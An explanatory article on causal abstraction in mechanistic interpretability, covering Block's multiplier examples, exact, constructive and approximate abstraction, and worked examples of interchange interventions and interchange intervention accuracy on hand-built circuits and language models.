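# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions: testing whether a hypothesized model is implemented inside a neural network

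## Why an agent's behavior leaves its internal computation open

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description of how a system works correctly simplifies a more detailed one. Artificial intelligence researchers use it mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which procedures neural networks run. A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers. Training sets the weights that determine how each number depends on earlier ones, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers can propose a short, readable procedure and use interchange interventions to test whether the network runs it. They run the network on one input, copy in an internal value from a run on another input, and compare the output with what the proposed procedure predicts.

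Researchers need interchange interventions because a network can give the same answers as a proposed procedure on every question but compute them differently. The same problem applies to agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. An observer may find a model of the environment that fits everything an agent does and still not know whether the agent uses that model.

### A table and a calculation

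Two machines multiply single digits. The first stores a table of 100 products and looks up the answer. The second runs a program that the philosopher Block describes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. An answer register starts at 0. The program checks whether the second number is 0 and halts if it is. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from the second number, adds the first number to the answer register, and checks again. For 3 × 4, the answer register goes 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

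The machines give the same answers to all 100 questions. A behavioral test that uses only those questions has only those answers as data, so it must give the same result for both machines. Repeating the questions or using better statistics can't distinguish them.

A question from outside the set can help distinguish the calculating machine from the table. The machine answers 12 × 3 with 36, while the table has no entry for it. But a longer table would have one, and for any finite set of questions, some table answers all of them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Only finitely many such conversations are possible, so programmers could in principle store every one in which the machine's replies would make sense. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what the two sides have typed so far and prints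 the next line. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are as sensible as a person's.

No such store could physically exist. Block's argument still holds, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. But a real network of limited size cannot hold a table for every input, so if it succeeds on a huge range of new inputs, it is unlikely to be relying purely on memorization. Its success still doesn't show which compact procedure it runs. Block illustrates this with a second pair of multipliers. One works in decimal throughout, and the other converts its inputs to binary, multiplies, and converts the result back. Neither needs a table of all the products, and they always give the same answers.

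The usual vocabulary for this comes from the vision scientist Marr (1982), who distinguished three levels of description and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The first level covers what the register computes and why (addition, because that is how prices ought to combine), the second covers how it represents numbers and the algorithm that works on them, and the third covers the physical machinery. Which procedure is running is a question about the second, algorithmic level, where several algorithms can often carry out the same process.

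Marr thought behavior could still provide some evidence at that level. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and evidence from human perception convinced Marr and a colleague, Tomaso Poggio, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Behavior can therefore rule out a candidate algorithm whose outputs differ from the system's, but it can't distinguish among candidates whose outputs all match.

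### Reaching inside

An experimenter who can open the two single-digit multipliers will quickly tell them apart. Partway through 3 × 4, after two additions, the calculating machine's answer register holds 6. If the experimenter stops the machine there and changes the 6 to 10, it adds 3 twice more when it resumes and returns 16. The table machine looks up its answer, so it has no running total to change.

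To make this kind of experiment precise, researchers use causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill and three rules:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3 (high), presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3, and the meat comes out at 3 (well done).

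An intervention overrides the rule for one variable and leaves every other rule in place. If we replace the rule for the flame with "Flame = 1", a low flame, the meat comes out at 1, rare, while the gas level stays at 3. The intervention affects the variables that depend on the flame, but not the flame's causes. Interventions therefore reveal more about a mechanism than correlations do. In ordinary use, gas level and flame rise and fall together whenever someone presses the igniter, and only an intervention shows which depends on which.

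*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits that give the same output for every input but differ under intervention. Both take four inputs, each 0 or 1. In the first circuit, a variable B1 is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for the last two inputs, and the output is 1 if B1 and B2 match. In the second circuit, a variable D1 also compares the first two inputs, but nothing downstream depends on it. Another variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2.

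The circuits agree on all 16 possible inputs. When every input is 0, both output 1. Forcing B1 to 0 in the first circuit then flips the output to 0, because B1 no longer matches B2, but forcing D1 to 0 in the second leaves the output at 1. Finding a variable in each circuit that tracks whether the first two inputs match would not have revealed this difference. However, the difference depends on which edits count as fair. The same paper describes a more elaborate edit, which also rewires D2, that makes the second circuit respond just as the first does to a change in B1.

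A neural network is also a causal model, but a large one. Its variables are its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input, and its weights determine the rules that relate them. The same paper includes a network of 13 variables that does the four-input matching task. One of its activations equals the first input minus the second, or 0 if that difference is negative, and a neighboring activation does the subtraction the other way round. When the two inputs are 1 and 0, these activations are 1 and 0. When the inputs match, both activations are 0. So if an experimenter runs the network on 1 and 0 and overwrites the first activation with 0, the later layers compute what they would have computed if the inputs had matched. This network was built by hand to make its parts easy to interpret, and the parts of trained networks seldom are.

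### Why networks suit the question

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's activity and change it only roughly. In a neural network, researchers can measure and alter every internal variable exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. They can also rerun the network on the same input as often as they like, changing one number each time. They can therefore test a claim about which procedure a network runs much more rigorously than the same claim about a person.

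Anyone with a network's weights can recompute each step, so in one sense its full causal story is already available, but a list of millions of multiplications explains little to a human reader. When a network has learned a matching task through training, inspecting its weights does not reveal whether it follows the compare-the-pairs procedure. Researchers therefore have to propose a readable hypothesis, and they risk producing what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a "just-so" story, an appealing account with no connection to the network's internals.

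Matching behavior doesn't show that a causal model describes the agent's internal computation, because some causal model always matches. A model that connects inputs directly to outputs, using a rule that lists the right output for each input, can reproduce any behavior perfectly without describing anything in between. A hypothesis can be tested against the network's internals once it includes an intermediate variable, such as B1 or the running total, and predicts what would happen if that variable took another value.

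### What a model that fits an agent might describe

When the network is an agent, the hypothesis is often about its environment. A policy is the function from an agent's observations and goal to its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a faulty machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. Given that goal and what the robot has observed so far, its policy returns the next action, such as starting the repair or heading down the corridor.

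"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term is applied to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. Richens and colleagues use a narrow sense, which is the useful one for testing. They define a world model as a set of estimated probabilities, close to the true ones, for each next state after each action. For the robot, one entry might be a 0.3 probability that a repair attempt gets a jammed machine running.

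An observer can infer such probabilities from an agent's choices. If a competent robot goes looking for the engineer, the repair probably had a lower chance of success. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines approximate transition probabilities for the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable environments and stochastic agents.

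The problem with the multipliers also arises here. Because the calculation uses only the policy, it recovers the same world model from two robots with the same policy, even if one plans its route with stored probabilities and the other looks up each action in a giant table. Richens and colleagues say that general agents "contain" world models, which is right in the sense that the policy contains enough information to calculate the probabilities. But this leaves open whether some part of the robot stores the number 0.3 and uses it. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly criticize earlier theorems of this family for inferring an internal structure from successful behavior without restricting how that structure maps onto the agent's parts.

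The figure of 0.3 that an observer recovers could be the actual success rate for repairs of this kind. It could also be part of the robot's subjective model, which is the model of the environment that the robot itself uses, if it uses one. Or it could be just the observer's compact summary of the robot's choices, corresponding to nothing the robot computes with.

The difference has practical consequences. Suppose a new tool raises the success rate to 0.9 and the robot keeps fetching the engineer. If the robot relies on an internal estimate, an engineer might find and correct it, which should change every decision that depends on it. If 0.3 was only a summary of the robot's choices, there is no estimate to correct, and the engineer may have to change the robot's behavior one situation at a time. A summary that fits the recorded choices may also fail when the robot gets an unfamiliar goal,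 whereas a model that the robot really uses is a better guide to what it will do. This is a large part of why people concerned with safety want access to an agent's world model.

An agent's behavior can sometimes reveal where its picture of the world differs from the world itself, because false beliefs can lead to revealing mistakes. More competent agents make fewer of these mistakes. To distinguish the agent's own picture from an observer's summary of its behavior, a researcher has to examine the agent's internal computation.

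### The steps of the test

A toy example from the Stanford AI Lab shows the test's five steps in order. A network adds three numbers and never makes an error, and the question is how it computes the sum.

The researcher first states a hypothesis as a small causal model, for instance that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then combines them. The next step is to align the model with the network by assigning each variable to a part of the network, such as the sum of the first two numbers to one hidden unit. The researcher then runs the network on one set of numbers while fixing that unit to the value it takes on another set, makes the matching change in the causal model, and compares the two outputs. The score is the share of these swaps after which the outputs agree. A network can answer every question correctly when nothing is swapped and still get less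 than a perfect score. Finally, the researcher decides what the score implies about the procedure the network runs and, when the network is an agent and the hypothesis is a world model, about how the agent represents its world.

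## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it made heart disease more likely and others found the opposite. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the contradiction to a badly chosen variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and by current medical consensus LDL promotes heart disease while HDL protects against it. If a patient has 100 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, adding 20 units of either brings the total to 170, but the effects on the heart are opposite, so we can't predict the effect of raising the total to 170 without knowing which kind was added.

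Temperature leaves out far more detail than total cholesterol does. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, and countless arrangements of them have the same temperature. Yet temperature alone is enough to predict the pressure in a sealed container as it is heated.

When researchers propose a procedure as a description of a neural network, one value of a variable such as "the first two inputs match" may stand for many patterns of activations. The procedure describes the network only if those patterns all have the same effect on the rest of the computation.

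### Intervene then translate, or translate then intervene

Two translations connect a low-level model L, such as a network with its activations as variables, to a high-level model H, such as a short procedure. The first, written τ (tau), takes a complete setting of L's variables and returns a setting of H's. For cholesterol, it adds LDL and HDL and leaves heart disease as it is. The second, written ω (omega), takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. Write L_i for L with intervention i in force, and Run(L_i) for the values that all its variables end up with. H is an *exact transformation* of L if

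τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the detailed model, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, makes it in the simple model and lets that run. Both routes must give the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition this way for models without randomness. Rubenstein and colleagues, who introduced it, allowed random inputs and required both routes to give the same probability distribution.

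Total cholesterol fails this test. Setting LDL to 120 and HDL to 50 translates into setting the total to 170, and so does setting LDL to 100 and HDL to 70. These two interventions lead to different levels of heart disease, but setting the total to 170 in the high-level model can give only one level. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that in a linear model, a researcher can replace many causes by their average, and many effects by theirs, if every cause has the same total influence on the effects. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because they influence the heart in opposite directions.

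Rubenstein and colleagues put two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that every manipulation H describes can be carried out. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and also fixes further variables, their translations must stand in the same relation.

Without the order requirement, ω could translate "do nothing" as an intervention. Suppose X1 varies at random and X2 always equals −X1, so their sum is 0 without any intervention. A high-level model in which the sum varies at random could still satisfy the equation if ω translated "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0". The probabilities would match, but the high-level model would describe an untouched system as one that somebody has manipulated.

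### Closing the loopholes

An exact transformation has to satisfy the equation only for the allowed interventions, which the researcher chooses. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show how little this can require. Their example uses any two deterministic models, each with a single fixed input, and allows only the empty intervention, which changes nothing. If τ maps every state of the first model to the one state in which the second ends up, the equation holds and the second model is an exact transformation of the first. The same construction makes the first an exact transformation of the second, even if one model describes the weather and the other describes a chess program. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, make the more general point that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two models.

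Beckers and Halpern first require a match for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs, which rules out this example, but two other problems remain. In one of their examples, X2 copies X1 in the first model, while the two variables are independent in the second. The first model allows interventions that set X1, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω translates "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1", the models match perfectly, although X1 causes X2 only in the first.

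To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of letting the researcher choose it freely. To translate a low-level intervention, they apply τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the results are exactly the high-level states compatible with fixing certain high-level variables, then fixing those variables is the translation. Otherwise, the intervention has no translation.

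In their voting example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this intervention translates into one on the high-level model. Fixing a single vote as "yes" only restricts the group's total to between 1 and 33, so it has no translation, because the high-level model can only fix a total at a specific value.

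The other problem is that a high-level model can have more detail than the low-level one. Someone could add a switch to H that is always on in practice, and let H behave arbitrarily when the switch is off. No low-level state corresponds to "off", so we can't test that part of H. Beckers and Halpern therefore require every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state.

### Constructive abstraction

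Even with these repairs, τ can mix low-level variables in complicated ways. Beckers and Halpern single out a simpler kind, *constructive abstraction*, as the one likely to be most useful in practice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build their account of neural networks on it. It starts from an alignment:

- Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap.
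- For each high-level variable, a map reads its value from the values in its group.
- Low-level variables outside every group are left over, and H has no variable for them.

Together, the maps determine τ and ω, where ω translates interventions that fix whole groups of variables. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω. H omits the leftover variables, but L still computes them and they still pass on their effects.

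Beckers and Halpern require each map to be defined for every combination of values in its group, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow a map to be undefined for some of them. The looser requirement suits neural networks, whose activations could in principle take many combinations of values that no input produces.

Requiring separate groups excludes some abstractions that support every high-level intervention. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, all such abstractions are constructive, but Englberger and Dhami (2025) give counterexamples in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. In the simplest, two concepts share two activations, and each concept corresponds to a diagonal direction in the plane they span. A researcher can change either concept separately, but each change affects both activations, so neither concept has its own group. Distributed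 alignment search handles such cases by rotating the coordinates before forming groups.

### Three operations on a model that finds a maximum

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment. They illustrate them on a small model that finds the larger of two positive numbers, X1 and X2. It uses the function ReLU, common in neural networks, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0:

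- Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
- Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)
- Z = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3) / 2

For inputs 5 and 3, the intermediate values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output Z is 5.

*Marginalization* removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Removing Y3 changes the last rule to Z = (Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2) / 2, which still gives 5. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that this is safe for variables that affect no other variable. In models without causal loops, it is also safe for variables that no allowed intervention sets.

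*Variable merge* combines several variables into one. For example, merging Y1 and Y2 gives a single variable Y*, whose value is the pair (2, 0) when the inputs are 5 and 3. The model still contains the same numbers, but we can no longer intervene on Y1 without also fixing Y2.

*Value merge* treats different values of a variable as the same. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson color caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A model of the bird can merge all shades of red into one value.

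In the maximum example, the abstraction reduces the pair to a yes-or-no value, Y*, which is 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second (that is, if Y2 is 0) and 0 otherwise. The output is X1 if Y* is 1 and X2 if Y* is 0. A person might likewise describe the task as seeing which number is larger and reporting it.

The simplified model gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, but it stops matching the detailed model when we intervene on Y*. If we run the detailed model on 5 and 3 but overwrite (Y1, Y2) with (8, 0), its value for inputs 9 and 1, the output is (8 + 0 + 5 + 3) / 2 = 8. In the simplified model, Y* is 1 for both pairs of inputs, so the same swap leaves the output at 5. The models disagree because the merge treats (2, 0) and (8, 0) as the same value, although they have different effects on Z.

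A different merge avoids the problem. If Y* is the sum Y1 + Y2, which equals the gap between the two numbers, then the rule Z = (Y* + X1 + X2) / 2 gives 8 after the swap, as the detailed model does. This merge combines only pairs that affect Z in the same way, such as (2, 0) and (0, 2). The exact abstraction is less intuitive than "report the larger number", but it describes how the model gets its answer, which is by adding the gap to the sum of the two numbers and halving the result.

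Researchers can also simplify a model too far. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show this with a causal model of bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbors and swapping those in the wrong order. They first remove the individual comparisons, leaving the state of the list after each pass. They then merge the passes and keep only the values on which the passes settle, leaving a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one. This model is an exact abstraction of bubble sort, but it fits every other correct sorting algorithm equally well.

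### A circuit and a network that implements it

In a complete example, the high-level model is the circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. As before, B1 and B2 record whether each pair matches (1 for a match), and the output, C, compares B1 with B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand to implement this circuit, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four activations each, and one output.

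The four activations in the first hidden layer are ReLU(X1 − X2), ReLU(X2 − X1), ReLU(X3 − X4) and ReLU(X4 − X3). The first two sum to p, the absolute difference between X1 and X2, and the last two sum to q, the absolute difference between X3 and X4. The second hidden layer contains ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output layer sums these with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, then applies ReLU. The output is 0 if the two pairs stand in the same relation and positive otherwise.

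With inputs of 0 and 1, each gap is either 0 or 1, so there are only four cases:

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Network output | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

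In the second and third rows, the weighted sum is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. In the last row, it is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The other 12 inputs add no new cases. For example, if the first pair is 0 and 1, the first two activations swap but p is still 1, so everything after the first hidden layer stays the same.

The alignment links each circuit input to the corresponding network input and C to the network's output, with C = 1 when the output is at most 0. It links B1 to the first two activations of the first hidden layer, with B1 = 1 if they are equal, and B2 to the other two by the same rule. In terms of the three operations, this marginalizes the second hidden layer, which isn't linked to any variable, merges the first into two pairs, and merges the values of each pair into "match" and "differ".

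We can check the equation for one intervention, which fixes the first two activations at 0 when the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. Both gaps are then 0, so the network's output is 0. Translating this result gives B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. On the other route, the intervention translates into setting B1 to 1. The circuit computes B2 = 1 because its last two inputs match, and therefore C = 1, so the two routes agree. Without the intervention, the network's output would have been 0.01 and C would have been 0.

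The routes also agree for every other value that binary inputs can produce in these activations. Each pair of activations can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the later layers depend only on the pair's sum, so any combination an experimenter copies in gives the same result as one of the four rows.

No input produces the values (1, 1), since X1 can't be both larger and smaller than X2. If an experimenter forces the first two activations to (1, 1) while the last two inputs match, p is 2 and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "different relation". But the two activations are equal, so the map for B1 would return 1, and the circuit would output "same relation". The map must therefore be undefined for (1, 1), which is why Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow undefined values.

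Fixing only one of the two activations has no translation either. If an experimenter holds the first activation at 0, the pair becomes (0, 0) when the inputs are 1 and 0 but stays at (0, 1) when they are 0 and 1. The later layers receive "match" in the first case and "differ" in the second, so no single setting of B1 corresponds to this intervention.

The definition also distinguishes this circuit from the other one that gives the same answers, in which D1 compares the first two inputs and D2 computes the final answer directly. B1's group would have to be D1. B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so its group would need both variables, but D1 already belongs to B1's group. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow an invertible change of variables before the grouping, and under that looser definition the second circuit also implements the first. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow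 in that change and whether it can be non-linear.

### When the match is only approximate

Exact abstraction is all-or-nothing, and useful scientific models usually don't satisfy it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a climate model that other researchers learned from winds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. One of its high-level states corresponds to El Niño, the periodic warming of that part of the ocean. The model's predictions of how changes in the wind affect the climate are useful but imperfect.

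Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues turn the equation into a score by choosing a similarity measure to compare the results of the two routes for each intervention, a probability distribution to weight the interventions, and a summary statistic, such as the mean, to combine the comparisons into one number.

In one example, the low-level model adds whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. To translate from the low level to the high level, we round every number down to a multiple of 10. For 12 + 25, the low-level sum of 37 rounds down to 30, and the high-level model also gives 30, by adding 10 and 20. For 17 + 25, the low-level sum of 42 rounds down to 40, but the high-level model still gives 30. The error, which is the difference between these two results, is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of the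 100 possible pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 4.5.

Each of the three choices can change that number. The mean error is 0 if every last digit is 0, and 10 if every last digit is 9. If the similarity measure records only whether the two results are equal, they agree 55% of the time when the digits are equally likely. If the summary statistic is the maximum instead of the mean, the error is 10.

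In their basic definition, Beckers and colleagues call H an approximate abstraction with error α if the largest distance between the two routes, over all allowed interventions and all inputs, is at most α. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact. A mean error of 0 is a weaker condition, because the mean ignores any intervention that has zero probability under the distribution.

A mean over inputs can hide a failure in the hand-built network. Geiger, Harding and Icard let the network's variables take any real value, which is why it has weights of −0.99. With binary inputs, the first two units of the second hidden layer would be enough. If the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, those two units add up to 2 and the other two subtract 3.96, so the network correctly outputs "same relation". But the other two units subtract too little when one pair's gap is more than 199 times the other's.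 For gaps of 200 and 1, the sum is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network wrongly outputs "different relation". A mean over inputs with similar gaps would miss this failure, but a maximum over all inputs would catch it.

The maximum can also be too strict. Someone could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model of the room's average temperature would then predict the effects badly. But heaters with fans don't heat rooms that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, which uses probabilities for the different ways of carrying out each high-level intervention. It averages the error over those ways and over the inputs, then takes the largest average among the high-level interventions.

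With neural networks, the researcher chooses which interventions to run and how often, so the distribution over interventions is part of the experiment's design. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful account for safety reasons, while a rougher one is enough for others. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for networks, is the special case in which the similarity measure depends only on whether the two outputs agree and the summary statistic is the mean.

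## Interchange interventions and how their accuracy is scored

To check constructive abstraction directly, a researcher would need the map that reads each high-level variable's value from its group of activations. This map was easy to write down for the hand-built network, but in a trained network, nobody knows in advance which pattern across hundreds of activations means "this pair matches". Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying a pattern that the network produced on an input for which the high-level variable has the desired value.

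### One swap, step by step

Suppose a researcher has aligned a high-level variable with some part of the network. One test uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source input and store the values of the aligned part.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the aligned part with the stored values and let the later layers compute from there.
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model, by running it on the base input with the variable fixed to its value on the source input.
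4. Compare the two outputs. The swap succeeds if they give the same answer.

One interchange intervention in the four-input matching task uses (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, and swaps B1, the variable for the first pair. In the hand-built network, B1 corresponds to the first two activations of the first hidden layer.

| Run | First hidden layer | Weighted sum at the output | Network's answer | B1, B2 | Circuit's answer |
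|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | 1, 0 | different |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | different | 0, 1 | different |
| Base after the swap | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1.98 | same | 0, 0 | same |

After the swap, the later layers receive the information that the first pair differs. The second pair also differs, so the two pairs now stand in the same relation, and the network's answer changes from "different" to "same", as the circuit predicts. Neither input produces "same" by itself, so the network must have combined information from the two runs rather than repeating its answer to either input.

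Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the high-level model to determine what the pattern (0, 1) means, so the researcher doesn't have to specify it. A pattern stands for the value the variable has on the input that produced it. This fails if two inputs produce the same pattern but the variable has different values on them. No consistent map then exists, and the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

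### From single swaps to a score

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that succeed. Write L(b, s) for the network's answer on base b after copying the aligned part from source s, and H(b, s) for the high-level model's answer after the matching swap. With n possible inputs,

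IIA = (1 / n²) × Σ [L(b, s) = H(b, s)]

The sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The order matters because copying from s into b is a different experiment from copying from b into s. When there are too many pairs to run, researchers estimate the score from a random sample of them.

Ordinary accuracy is the special case of interchange intervention accuracy in which the base and the source are the same input. Copying values from a run on the same input changes nothing, so the test only compares the network's normal answer with the high-level model's. In the four-input task, ordinary accuracy covers 16 of the 256 pairs, and the other 240 can reveal failures that it misses.

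A very small network from the same paper shows the difference. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its first hidden unit computes 0.45 × (first input) + 0.05 × (second input), and its second computes 0.05 × (first input) + 0.5 × (second input). The network outputs "true" if the two units' values add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four input combinations. The hypothesis is that the first unit represents the first input and the second unit represents the second input.

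When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first unit should make the network answer "true", because according to the hypothesis it now has a 1 from each side. But the copied value is 0.45 and the second unit holds 0.5, so the total is 0.95 and the network answers "false". On (1, 1) the total is 1.05 only because each unit also gets a little from the other input. With 16 pairs for each of the two units there are 32 swaps, and six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network on one failed swap, using the high-level model's answer as the target. After a single update all 32 swaps succeeded, and the network's ordinary answers hadn't changed.

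### A circuit with perfect behavior and a score of 50%

The second circuit of Geiger, Harding and Icard fails more thoroughly when a researcher aligns B1 with D1 to test whether it works like the first circuit. Its output ignores D1 and copies the answer already in D2, although the alignment looks excellent because D1 equals B1 on every input.

But swapping D1 never changes the output, so the second circuit always gives its base answer. If the first pairs of the base and the source both match or both differ, B1 keeps its value, the predicted answer is also the base answer, and the swap succeeds. Otherwise B1 changes, the predicted answer flips, and the swap fails. Eight of the 16 inputs have a matching first pair, so for any base, half of the sources leave B1 unchanged. The swap therefore succeeds for 128 of the 256 base-source pairs, and the IIA is 50%.

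Swapping D2 instead also gives the predicted answer for only half of the base-source pairs. The circuit then gives the source's answer, which equals the predicted answer only when the second pairs of the base and the source stand in the same relation. Swapping D1 and D2 together has the same effect as swapping D2 alone, so no choice among the circuit's own variables scores above 50%, but a change of variables before the swap can produce a perfect score.

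### What to compare a score with

Random guessing would also score 50% on a question with two possible answers. The small network's 81.25% is only 6.25 points above what a network would score if its answer never changed, because the hypothesis predicts no change in 24 of the 32 swaps, or 75%. The other eight swaps, where the predicted answer differs from the base answer, are the informative ones, and the small network gets four of them right.

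*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls such pairs "impactful". They provide the evidence because swapping an irrelevant part of the network leaves the output unchanged, which is the wrong answer on these pairs. When only the 128 impactful pairs are counted, the second circuit's accuracy drops from 50% to 0%, while the hand-built network gets all 128 right.

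*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports a test of whether one token's internal state in a multimodal language model carried an intermediate result that the rest of the computation would use. The experimenters copied the state from one run into another for 16 pairs of problems at 24 combinations of layer and position. None of the 384 swaps produced the predicted new answer. As a control, they also copied states from a run on the same input, and the model kept its original answer in all 128 trials. The control shows that the copying procedure works, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

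Pairs with no predicted change are still worth running as a check. If there are only two possible answers, a swap so damaging that it always flips the answer would score 100% on pairs where a change is predicted and 0% on the rest. It is therefore best to report accuracy separately for the two groups.

Researchers can also compare the aligned part with other parts. The *Circuit Condensation* (2026) experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a published account of how GPT-2 does this, some attention heads, the components that move information between words, suppress the repeated name, and later heads copy the remaining name to the output. The experimenters scored this account on three versions of the model: the original, one they had trained further to concentrate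 the behavior in a smaller circuit, and a comparison version with matched accuracy. Swapping the heads that copy the name gave 0.995 for both the original and the concentrated version, and 0.985 for the comparison. Swapping the earlier heads gave 0.645 for the original, 0.930 for the concentrated version and 0.735 for the comparison. A score near 1 is easy to get close to the output, because a part that already holds the answer will carry it across however the earlier parts computed it. The experimenters also used randomly chosen heads as a control.

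Copying the entire state at a location provides another reference point, since it requires no choice about which part matters. In the hand-built network, copying the whole first hidden layer gives the source's answer and scores 50% as a test of B1, compared with 100% for the correct pair of activations. In many language-model experiments, however, the hypothesis predicts the source's answer, so copying everything should score well. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that parts selected by training often move the output further than the whole state that contains them. For movie reviews in one small model, a learned part of the final state shifted the log odds of "terrible" over "great" three times as far as the whole state did. IIA can't show this difference because it records only which answer the model gives the higher probability, so if both swaps change the answer,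 each counts as one success.

### Swapping several variables at once

IIA compares only the final outputs, whereas exact abstraction requires every high-level variable to match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show that this difference doesn't matter when the high-level model has a single intermediate variable. In that case, if every swap succeeds, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. But with several intermediate variables, swapping them one at a time can miss serious errors.

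Suppose a network decides whether a number lies between 5 and 10. It makes the same check five times in parallel and answers "yes" if at least four of the checks are positive. A researcher proposes a different model with five variables. Two record whether the number is at least 5, two record whether it is at most 10, and one records whether both hold. This model also answers "yes" if at least four are positive.

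Every swap of a single variable succeeds. If the base number is in range, at least four variables stay positive whatever the researcher copies into the fifth. If it is out of range, one swap brings the total to at most three in the proposed model and one in the network. The IIA is therefore 100%, even though no part of the network checks only one of the two limits. Under the proposed model, no single swap should change the answer, so a researcher who counted impactful pairs would have had a warning.

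The mistake shows up when both of the "at least 5" variables are swapped together. With 3 as the base and 7 as the source, the proposed model has four positives after the swap and outputs "yes", while the network has two and outputs "no".

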